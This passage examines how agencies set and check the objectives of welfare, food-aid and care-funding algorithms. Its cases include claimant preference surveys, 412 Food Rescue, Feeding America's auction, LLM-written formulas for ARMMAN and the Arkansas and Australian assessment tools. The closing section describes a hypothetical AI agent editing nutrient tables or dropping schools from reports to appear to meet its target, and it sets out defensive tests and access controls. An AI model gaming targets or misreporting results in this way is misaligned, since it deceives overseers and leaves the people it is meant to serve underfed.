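In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the US and UK how they would trade faster welfare decisions against more wrongful denials. They had already published the first two of their three experiments in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024).

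In the first experiment, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, considered 36 imaginary AI systems. One would decide a claim in seven weeks instead of the eight a public servant takes, but would make 5 per cent more false rejections. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest had to answer as if they belonged to the other group (claimants or non-claimants).

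The second experiment had 1,462 participants in the UK, nearly half of whom claimed Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. The usual wait was four weeks. Participants earned 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's average.

| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful denials accepted for each week saved | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| Claimants' willingness to use AI, compared with others' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
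| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not statistically significant) |

In both countries, people accepted about 0.2 percentage points more wrongful denials for each 1 per cent cut in the wait. British participants seem twice as tolerant of these denials when the cut is measured in weeks, because a week is a quarter of the British wait but only an eighth of the American one. The third experiment, which described waits in percentages, produced the same figure. People may therefore have responded to the share of the wait saved rather than the number of weeks.

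If 100,000 entitled people apply, the American answers imply that one wrongful denial is as bad as about 42 weeks of waiting, and the British answers imply 20 weeks. An agency could get either number by changing the length of the wait in the question, which makes the answers hard to copy into an objective function.

The third experiment also suggests that claimants' reluctance may not come from a greater fear of being refused. 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave wrongful denials about the same weight as other people did, but gave speed only half as much weight. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants don't recognise. The experiment couldn't identify these priorities because it varied only speed and wrongful denials. A survey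 with fixed questions can measure how much people mind a harm only if its designers already know about that harm.

Sympathy doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In the UK experiment, the researchers found no good evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits or knew someone who was claiming. Claimants also made mistakes, underestimating in the third experiment how much other people cared about wrongful denials.

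#### What an average hides

In the first experiment, the average answer for the whole sample was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants', because there were four times as many non-claimants. A larger sample would make the overall average more precise but would not move it closer to the claimants' average.

Suppose claimants make up a fifth of the public and would accept one extra percentage point of wrongful denials for each week saved, while everyone else would accept three. The average is 2.6 points. An agency that relied on this average could introduce a system that adds two points per week saved. The system would have the support of 80 per cent of the public, but all the claimants, who are the only people it might wrongly refuse, would oppose it.

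Dong and colleagues measured much smaller differences, about six points on a 100-point scale. Taxpayers also have a legitimate interest in how a welfare office runs. But they don't go hungry when it makes a mistake, so an agency should at least report claimants' answers separately. It could also use claimants' answers to set the limit on wrongful denials, and the wider public's answers to choose among the systems that stay within it.

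### Models that vote in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food from shops and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff decided who got each donation, often based on convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes similarly skewed results in a scheme that matches truckloads of rejected food with food banks.

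Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to write the allocation rule themselves:

1. The researchers picked eight factors that people had raised in earlier interviews, such as travel time, local poverty, the number of clients and the weeks since the last donation. They kept the factors that came up most often and had reliable data.
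2. Each of 23 participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation.
3. Software found the weights that best explained each person's answers. An organisation's score is the sum of each factor multiplied by its weight.
4. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who compared the two versions, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.
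5. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks every organisation that could take it. The ranks earn points, from zero for last place up to one less than the number of organisations for first place. This is called the Borda rule.
6. A member of staff sees the 12 organisations with the most points and makes the final choice.

Participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Suppose the groups rank three organisations like this:

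| Group | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46 votes) | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
| Recipients and volunteers (43 votes) | Shelter | Youth club | Pantry |
| Donors (11 votes) | Youth club | Shelter | Pantry |

The shelter wins with 143 points, against 92 for the pantry and 65 for the youth club. The Borda rule favours options that most people find acceptable, so the largest group doesn't automatically get its first choice. But ranks don't record how strongly people feel. In this example, a group with five votes could change an organisation's score by at most 10 points out of a possible 200, however badly the decision would hurt it.

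The way the researchers asked also affected the weights. The paired questions led one manager to focus on travel time, while the rule she wrote by hand favoured poorer areas. She chose the model learned from her answers to the paired questions because she found it more realistic. A man from a recipient organisation chose his handwritten rule, which predicted 76 per cent of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

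#### What changed on paper

The researchers tested the combined models on 1,760 donations that staff had allocated between March and August 2018.

| | Staff's choices | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half that received least | 5% | 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

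The Gini index is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all. Choosing organisations at random would have given an index of 32.

The models spread donations more evenly and shortened the trips, so the old allocation had been both wasteful and unequal. *WeBuildAI* attributes part of the imbalance to memory, since staff tended to pick organisations they had recently used. Once the wasted travel is gone, sending more food to poorer areas may well require longer drives.

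This test involved no actual deliveries. The researchers excluded organisations that were closed or didn't handle that type of food, but organisations also turn down donations for other reasons, and those refusals may have forced staff to look further away. The Gini index also gives a programme with 20 clients the same weight as a pantry with 500, so a distribution that is equal between organisations can be unequal between the people they feed.

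The process showed that staff had been wrong to assume that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied widely, and one employee wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from people who complained. Staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations.

The process was less likely to reveal an unknown harm to the people who ate the food, because none of them took part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients rarely knew where the food came from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. These staff probably know their clients better than the average taxpayer, but the welfare experiments suggest that relying on their guesses about clients is risky. Even if a client had mentioned a problem in the earlier interviews, it would have become a factor only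 if enough other people had raised it and somebody had data on it.

Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that organisations can ignore public input or use it to justify bad outcomes. A charity that calls its rule "community-built" when no client has had a vote runs some of that risk, even if the rule is better than the old one.

### Bidding for truckloads

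Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, used to allocate it through a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had received compared with the number of poor people in its area. When a truckload became available, the food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept it. It lost its place whether or not it accepted.

The queue was meant to give every client the same weight of food, and it did this almost perfectly. Prendergast (2017) reports in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* that a food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more food. But the queue also offered potatoes to Idaho's food bank when its warehouse was already full of them.

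Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' stock, and the rest came directly from shops and manufacturers. Its head office didn't know what the food banks already had, how much fridge space they had left, or what they would run out of the following week, so it treated a pound of cereal and a pound of potatoes as equal.

In 2005 it introduced an auction that uses an internal currency called shares:

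1. Each food bank receives shares in proportion to the need in its area. It can't buy them with money.
2. About 50 truckloads go on offer each day, and food banks submit secret bids before noon or 4 p.m.
3. The highest bidder gets the load and pays what it bid. Food banks can also bid a negative amount for unpopular loads, which means they earn shares by taking them.
4. At midnight, the system returns the day's spent shares to all the food banks according to need. If they spent 10,000 shares in total, a food bank with 2 per cent of national need gets 200 back.

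Prendergast helped design the system with a committee that included eight food bank directors. One of them, John Arnold, told him, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The directors feared that large food banks would outbid small ones, and several rules came from their objections. In an open auction, a large food bank could assign someone to watch the screen and bid at the last moment, so the committee chose secret bids. Small food banks can also borrow shares for an expensive load, split a truckload with others, or ask Feeding America to bid for them. The committee identified these possible harms by talking to people before anyone had placed a bid.

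#### What the bids revealed

From 2005 to 2011, a pound of cereal cost food banks as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Produce was cheap because most food banks already had plenty from other donors and had almost no use for a little more, not because they thought it was worthless. Head office could not have worked out this price from the information it had.

Food banks then made very different choices. A quarter of them received less than half as much food by weight as they had under the queue, and another quarter received twice as much. An auditor who still measured success by equal weight would have judged the new system a failure.

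Prendergast divides the food banks into "food rich", which bought more of the expensive foods than average, and "food poor", which bought less. Partly because the food rich often left shares unspent, the food poor got 66 per cent more of the cheaper foods than before and 10 per cent more of the expensive ones. He concludes that resources moved to the neediest areas, which is plausible, but he classified food banks by what they bought, not by their stocks or by how hungry their clients were.

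The supply of food rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast puts the increase around the time of the switch to the auction at roughly 100 million pounds. Food banks could now sell surplus stock to one another for shares, but these sales added only about 12 million pounds a year. There was no comparison group, so the auction may not have caused the rest of the increase.

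The protections for small food banks seem to have worked. About 11 per cent of winning bids used credit, which only the smaller half of food banks could get. Nobody ever appealed to the committee set up to hear fairness complaints, though this is weaker evidence. Arnold became one of the system's keenest users. The auction was still running twice a day in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

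### People who cannot bid

The bids show which foods each food bank wants, but Feeding America still decides how much weight each area deserves when it hands out the shares. This is an advantage over willingness-to-pay surveys, where a richer person can offer more for the same need. But a family wrongly left out of the count has no shares, so its hunger doesn't affect the prices.

Prendergast thinks the auction works for two main reasons. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses one auction can wait for the next. The same food banks take part year after year, so it is worthwhile to save shares. Neither condition holds for a family that has run out of food. A hungry child can't save her shares for a later auction, and a refugee may have moved on by next month. Bidding also takes time, a phone and some confidence with numbers, and the people who most need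 help often lack one of these.

A programme could keep the budget but replace the auction with fixed prices. Each household would get points to spend on a list of foods, with a guaranteed minimum ration. In the firewood example, families would not choose the beans, and a field worker who noticed could ask them why.

The same approach can measure some harms that don't involve food in kilograms of grain. Suppose households can collect 10 kg of grain an hour's walk away or 9 kg nearby. Those who choose the nearer depot value avoiding the walk at more than a kilogram of grain. But a frail widow might accept only 5 kg to avoid it, and the programme shouldn't cut her ration that much just because she would accept it. It should treat her choice as a reason to put a depot near her.

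### Turning an official's sentence into a formula

Increasingly, officials can instead state their goal in ordinary words and let a language model choose the weights. Researchers have studied this most closely with ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many women stop listening. A phone call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but there are far more women than health workers can call.

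ARMMAN's software estimates how likely each woman is to start or stop listening, with and without a call, and directs calls to where they will do most good. By default, it values every listener equally. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, used Google's Gemini Pro to change those values:

1. An official writes a sentence saying which women should have priority.
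2. The language model receives the sentence and a list of recorded facts about the women, such as age, education and whose phone they use. It writes several possible formulas for the value of each listener.
3. A simulation works out how much each group would benefit under each formula.
4. The language model compares the results with the sentence, picks the best formula and tries to improve it.

The researchers tested 16 requests in simulation, using data from 7,668 mothers. On a scale where random calls score 0 and the researchers' own formula scores 1, the language model averaged 0.93 and the default averaged 0.57. ARMMAN did not use the system to allocate real calls.

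The scores measure how closely the results match what the researchers meant, but the sentence alone often doesn't settle that. For a request to favour older women, the formulas were:

| Formula | Value of a listener in the oldest group | Value of any other listener | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Language model's first attempt | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Language model's revised version | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

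All three favour older women, and such a request leaves the amount open. A request about "technically challenged" women was vaguer still. The researchers meant women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone, but the language model's first formula also included women who couldn't read or who took calls in the evening. Its second formula required a husband's phone and registration through certain organisations. Behari and colleagues accept that a person may have to resolve such ambiguities.

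Asking for two priorities makes the problem worse. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, show that a model can turn "and" into either multiplication or addition. If an official asks for priority for low-income women and older women, the values could be:

| | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income and older | 1 | 2 |
| Low-income only | 0 | 1 |
| Older only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

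Under the first formula, a poor young mother gets no more priority than a rich one. That would probably surprise the official who wrote the sentence, but both formulas are reasonable readings of it.

#### Groups that nobody mentioned

Giving one group priority takes calls away from others. When Verma and colleagues asked a language model to prioritise low-income women, the formula it chose also reduced the benefit to highly educated women, whom the request hadn't mentioned.

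They tried two ways to prevent this, in simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls per round. In the first, they added a request to the prompt not to disturb other groups. In the second, the language model wrote 20 formulas, and separate software scored each one for its benefit to the priority groups and its side effects.

| Who picks the formula | Gain for priority groups | Shift among other groups |
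|---|---|---|
| Language model, given priorities only | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Language model, also asked to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Scoring software, given priorities only | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Scoring software, also scoring side effects | 15.4% | 0.10 |

The shift is how far benefits moved between income, education or age groups that the request did not mention. Asking the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced the shift and eliminated the gain. Scoring side effects separately cut the shift by about two-thirds without making the priority groups worse off.

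The official still has to choose the rule the software uses to combine the scores. Suppose one formula raises the benefit to low-income women by 20 per cent and to older women by 2 per cent, while another raises both by 9 per cent. A rule that adds the gains favours the first formula, 22 to 18, while a rule that compares each formula's smaller gain favours the second, 9 to 2. Choosing between these rules is a decision about fairness, which the official now has to make openly.

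The method protects only groups that can be identified in the data. Verma and colleagues had data on income, education and age, so they could not have detected a loss to women who share a phone. They also had to invent the effects of the calls, because ARMMAN had made too few calls to estimate their effects well.

#### Later attempts

*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) argues that no person can know which of so many women most deserves a call, so it learns the formula from goals that health experts set for whole groups. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead train language models to write better formulas, and the first of these focuses on errors in the preference data used for training.

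*VORTEX* (2025) keeps the programme's original goal in the calculation and uses a language model to balance it against what the official asks for. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) explains that this matters because a formula based only on stated preferences can distort the programme's underlying purpose. It adds that turning each piece of expert advice into numbers can take a lot of work and expertise.

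Asking a language model to judge what is fair wouldn't avoid that work. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgements about dividing scarce goods with people's in matched scenarios. The models tended to prefer stricter fairness rules and were more self-interested. Their answers also changed with how the researchers presented the information, and further training on current data did little to bring them into line with people's.

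Even a better model can't recover a ratio the official never chose. It is safer to have the model write several formulas for the same sentence and show how many calls or rations each group would get under each one. Older women, or the families short of firewood, could then look at the results before anyone picks a formula.

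## Checking an objective before and after launch

One way to check an objective is to let people see what each formula would do before anyone picks one. Engineers distinguish two kinds of check. **Verification** means checking that a system followed its objective and rules. **Validation** means checking that the objective and rules match what people want. The lunch of porridge and stew passes verification because it supplies 6 mg of iron at the lowest possible cost, but it fails validation because the children eat only 4 mg.

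Auditors mostly verify, because they need a written standard to judge a system against. Verification can still uncover serious faults. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined how Australian agencies used automated processes to cancel jobseekers' benefits. The law had changed to give officials a new discretion, but the agencies hadn't updated their computer system. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* reports that the cancellations were unlawful. Updating the software would fix the mismatch with the law, but it wouldn't show whether cancelling benefits helps anyone find work. Evidence for validation usually comes from outside the system, in school bins, clinics and people's homes.

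### Before launch

The easiest check is to look at the most extreme plans a system can produce. Dantzig did this by accident when he tried to follow his own diet. A planner can do it deliberately by allowing slightly more than the lowest cost and having the solver maximise or minimise one quantity. The cheapest lunch costs 55 cents. With a limit of 60 cents, the solver can choose anything from two-thirds of a portion of porridge to three whole portions. Those lunches cost almost the same, but children would care a great deal which one they got, so the planner has found a goal missing from the objective.

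For software that decides benefits, the extreme cases are the people whose payments would change most. Checking extreme cases takes a day or two in either kind of programme, but reviewers catch only results they recognise as absurd. They would miss a lunch with too little iron because it looks ordinary.

Publishing the binding constraints and their shadow prices takes almost no extra work, because a linear solver calculates them along with the plan. Outsiders can then see which rules raise the cost. For a scoring tool, the equivalent is a table of how many dollars or hours each answer adds. But a goal that nobody wrote down has no shadow price. Shadow prices also stop being reliable when the plan can't split a bus or a school, so the planner has to change each rule in turn by one unit and solve the problem again.

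Varying the weights shows whether a disagreement about values affects the result. The lunch switches from two porridges to one of each when the penalty for missing iron reaches 7.5 cents a milligram. Officials whose estimates range from 10 to 20 cents don't need to agree on a figure, because the menu is the same throughout that range. They do need to agree if their estimates range from 5 to 10 cents, because the menu changes within that range. Trying three values for each of six weights takes 729 runs, or about two hours at ten seconds each. It would take 15 days with a model as slow as Boston's, which needed half an hour per run. These runs test only the goals already in the formula.

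An agency can also run the new rule on old applications and compare the results with what staff decided. This is a good way to find coding mistakes and see which groups would lose out. It takes a few weeks if the records are in order. But the old decisions may have been wrong, and people who never applied aren't in the records. Live applicants can also differ from past ones, as Amsterdam found when its corrected model developed a new bias.

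In a **parallel run**, the system scores live applicants for several months while staff go on making the decisions, so nobody loses a benefit because of a fault in the system. The agency has to pay for both methods at once, and it still won't learn how applicants and caseworkers behave once the scores affect decisions.

A planner can also show decision-makers three or four plans that cost nearly the same but put the burden on different people. People often notice what they object to only when they see it, as Boston's families did with their new school times. Showing the plans takes a few weeks of meetings. But the analyst picks which plans to show, and they may all omit the same thing.

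### After launch

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-out in random order | The system's effect on anything the agency measures | Slow or rare harms; changes that hit every area at once | Survey staff; some areas wait months |
| A paired measure for each target | Gains that come at the expense of a known goal | Harms outside both measures | Low if the data exist; no delay |
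| Samples of people refused or no longer enrolled | Wrongful denials that nobody appealed | People who never applied | Home visits; a few weeks |
| Measurement by an outside body | Errors the agency has reason to overlook | Anything the agency can withhold | A separate budget; months to arrange access |
| A stopping rule fixed in advance | Harm above an agreed limit | Harms the rule doesn't name | Cheap to write, expensive to obey |

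Launching in random order suits an agency that can't launch everywhere at once. With 90 districts, it could launch in 30 each term, draw lots for the order and compare the districts that have started with those still waiting. A similar comparison in the Jharkhand trial showed that fingerprint checks had not reduced leakage. The method is weakest on diffuse harms, since detecting a one-percentage-point rise in anaemia can require a sample of tens of thousands of children.

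A paired measure is a second figure that gets worse when someone meets the target in the wrong way. Uptake is a paired measure for plate waste, and the number of women still on the list is one for the share who pass a face scan. The denial error rate could be paired with the payment error rate, but publishing both achieves little if only one has consequences. In the US, the share of benefits that states pay depends only on the payment error rate.

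Sampling refusals is relatively cheap because estimating the share that are wrong takes far fewer cases than detecting a small change in that share. If 17 per cent of refusals are wrong, re-examining 400 at random will usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of the true figure. At $100 a visit, that costs $40,000. The agency should also sample people who dropped out without a refusal. Finding those who never applied takes a general household survey, which costs more.

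Whoever measures the results shouldn't gain from the savings. At least three US states falsified their audits of food benefits when money depended on the result. An outside body also needs a legal right to the data and the software, or it may be unable to finish its audit, as happened to Amnesty International in Telangana.

A stopping rule might commit an agency to suspend a system if more than 5 per cent of the refusals in its sample are wrong. Officials should write the rule before launch, because afterwards they will have a budget and a reputation to defend. They also need to allow for false alarms caused by chance. If they test every month and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, they have a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. Cutting the monthly risk to about 0.4 per cent reduces the yearly risk to 5 per cent.

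#### When delay does harm

A government that waits for evidence may leave people hungry in the meantime. Testing Sri Lanka's cheaper school menus for a term would have needed a very good justification if it had left some children without lunch during that term.

How long an agency should delay a launch depends on how confident it already is in the system. Suppose a new system has a 70 per cent chance of doing $1 million of good a month and a 30 per cent chance of doing $2 million of harm a month, and nobody would notice the harm for two years. Launching everywhere at once would be worth $2.4 million on average over those two years. Starting with a three-month trial in a tenth of the programme would be worth $14.7 million on average if the trial reliably showed whether the system was harmful, because the agency could drop a harmful system.

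If the chance of a good result is 95 per cent, launching at once is slightly better, at $20.4 million against $20.2 million. The objection to delay is therefore strong for small changes to a familiar system. It is also stronger where people can spot mistakes quickly and undo them easily, as when a school can bring back last month's menu. It is weaker where a mistake could leave a family without rations for three months, because restoring the rations later doesn't make up for the missed meals.

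### Overrides, appeals and the Arkansas algorithm

Agencies often respond to worries about software by pointing out that an official can replace its decision (an **override**) or that the person affected can ask for a new one (an **appeal**). Both can help individuals, but two home care programmes show that they may reveal little about the system's objective.

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set hours of home care for elderly and disabled people on Medicaid, US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgement. Now they asked a long list of questions, and the algorithm put each person in a category with a fixed allowance. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who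 assessed her could not change the result.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost hours, and the litigation exposed two faults. The software company had used a version of the algorithm that didn't account for diabetes problems. The system also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

One person's appeal would have been unlikely to uncover this, because a single low allowance might come from a nurse's mistake or a harsh rule. A coding fault becomes obvious only to someone who can read the code or compare many people with the same condition. Running the nurses' earlier cases through the system before launch and sorting the results by diagnosis would probably have found both faults.

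In 2018 a state judge struck the system down because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. The litigation did check the algorithm, but more than two years late and after many people had gone without care. It did not settle how many hours of care a woman with cerebral palsy needs, and an algorithm with both faults corrected could still have allowed her too few.

### Australia's aged-care tool

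Australia introduced Support at Home, which pays for older people's care in their own homes, on 1 November 2025. An assessor enters a person's answers and test results into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the person's funding level, and another sets their priority in the queue. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), states that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

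Assessors can override the tool only in narrow circumstances, according to emails and guidance in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). They can recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care. They can also recommend residential care if they aren't recommending continuing home support as well. They can't raise someone's level of home support, for example from 3 to 4, which is the change that matters to most people who think they got too little.

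The department argues that the algorithm gives people with the same clinical needs the same funding. This is a real advantage, because assessors disagree with each other and overrides might go mainly to people whose families argue well.

#### What the department tested

The algorithm drew on 22,002 assessments from a trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, but not the model the department built from them. It found gaps in the data, including very few cognitive tests in the first half of the trial. It also advised that a system meant to set funding should first have a parallel run, a period in which it does not affect anyone's money. The review's scope did not include whether the tool worked well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

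The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing heard the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The department cites the 22,000 assessments as live trials. They tested the tool's questions and supplied data, but they didn't test the funding decisions that the finished algorithm would make.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review then rose nearly sixfold. According to Aged Care Insite, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told a radio interviewer that less than half a per cent of 180,000 assessments had led to such a request, which he took as a sign that the tool was fair and accurate. The rate would also be below half a per cent if 4 per cent of people had received too little and one in ten of them had asked for a review. Clinical assessors, one of whom resigned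 in protest, compared the process to "Russian roulette" (HelloCare, 2026).

The department's first remedy was to let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments. Experts in the sector called this a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing helps when someone has entered a wrong answer. But an assessor who thinks the answers are right and the funding is wrong may be tempted to change the answers until the funding goes up. The records would then contain no sign that the assessor disagreed with the algorithm's result. An override with written reasons would instead leave a list of the cases where the algorithm fails.

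#### What the reviews of 2026 found

Egan (2026) reports in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* that the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool in June but left human oversight out of it. An opposition senator, Anne Ruston, proposed a law to restore assessors' authority.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate in July, came closest to examining the objective. The Inspector-General argues that features of the programme, including the algorithm, also serve to ration care and limit spending, and found no clear evidence that the department had worked out how the programme's parts would together keep people independent. If the programme's settings push people into hospital or residential care sooner, the extra cost of that care may exceed the savings on home support. The Inspector-General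 also objects to relying on complaints, because this puts the burden on people who may be too frail or too unsure of themselves to complain.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises a report published on 26 October by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that public information didn't adequately explain how answers lead to results. The department had published details of the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it wasn't clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce a decision. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

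A month later, a Senate committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) points out that this wouldn't fix the scoring that caused the mistakes. An override also helps only if staff use it, and accepting the software's result may be less work, as it was in Telangana.

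The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, or how often people got a wrong one. Open Forum had already noted the lack of studies on whether the assessments predict the services people later need. The department could begin checking the results by asking independent clinicians to assess a random sample of recent applicants without seeing the algorithm's result. If the clinicians' funding levels were sometimes higher than the algorithm's and sometimes lower, the problem would be inconsistency. If they were nearly always higher, the algorithm would be systematically underfunding people, and overriding individual results, however many, would not be a sensible way to correct that.

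As of December 2026, assessors still can't change a funding level. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to reach Parliament in the first half of that year.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's duties for these high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless the design changes significantly.

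Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, test for accuracy, keep logs and design the system so that a person can disregard or reverse its output. Developers of benefits software can assess their own compliance. Before using the system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover which groups the system might harm and how they can complain.

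One provision of the Act deals with the objective directly, by requiring the developer's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for, along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. Such a record would have been useful in Arkansas or Australia. But nobody has to show that the objective is the right one, and the developer doesn't have to publish the documentation. The rights assessment could lead an agency to count wrongful denials, though the Act sets no limit on them.

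The Act also has gaps for food programmes. A solver that plans menus or lorry routes doesn't decide who qualifies for a benefit, so it falls outside this category even if its plans leave people badly fed. Software that only applies rules written entirely by people may not count as AI under the Act, and an algorithm like Australia's could be a borderline case.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) covers federal agencies' use of AI. Under it, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to government benefits. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these systems. They must test each system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, keep a person accountable and offer those affected a way to appeal.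 Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review the impact assessment. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

The impact assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit and support them with figures or other analysis. This is closer to validation than anything in the EU's rules, but the agency chooses what counts as a benefit. A tool that lowered the payment error rate could pass on that figure alone, even if it drove entitled families away. The memorandum also directs agencies to seek public feedback where appropriate, which might identify these families. But the memorandum doesn't bind states, so it doesn't apply to the software that Michigan and Nevada bought for SNAP.

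### When the planner is an AI agent

A solver can change only the quantities it is allowed to choose. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a long task using files and other software, may also be able to change the data behind its target. An agent told to eliminate iron shortfalls in school lunches could alter the iron content of stew in the nutrient table, or drop schools with poor figures from the report. It would then appear to have met the target without improving the menus.

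An agency can test for this before launch by giving an agent practice tasks that reward cheating and counting how often it cheats. If one model cheated in 1 per cent of runs and another in half of them, choosing the first would greatly reduce the risk. The agency should test again whenever the supplier changes the model. It should treat the rate as a rough guide, because real menu planning may reward cheating more or less than the tests do.

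Even a low rate of cheating can be hard to catch by checking plans. Suppose an agent plans lunches on 190 school days and cheats on 1 per cent of them, independently each day. It has an 85 per cent chance of cheating at least once in the year, but a manager who carefully reads 20 of the plans has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none of the cheating. In practice the days may not be independent, because an agent that finds a shortcut once may take it every time the same situation comes up. Testing would then find the problem quickly if it included that situation, but might never find it otherwise.

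Some of the remedies are ordinary controls on access. The agency can give the agent read-only access to the nutrient tables, prices and list of recipients, and use a separate program to recalculate every total. It can also run some checks that the agent doesn't know about in advance, such as school visits. Recalculating the totals won't catch an agent that leaves hard-to-reach families out of the plan, so someone also has to compare the plan with an independent list of the people it is supposed to feed.
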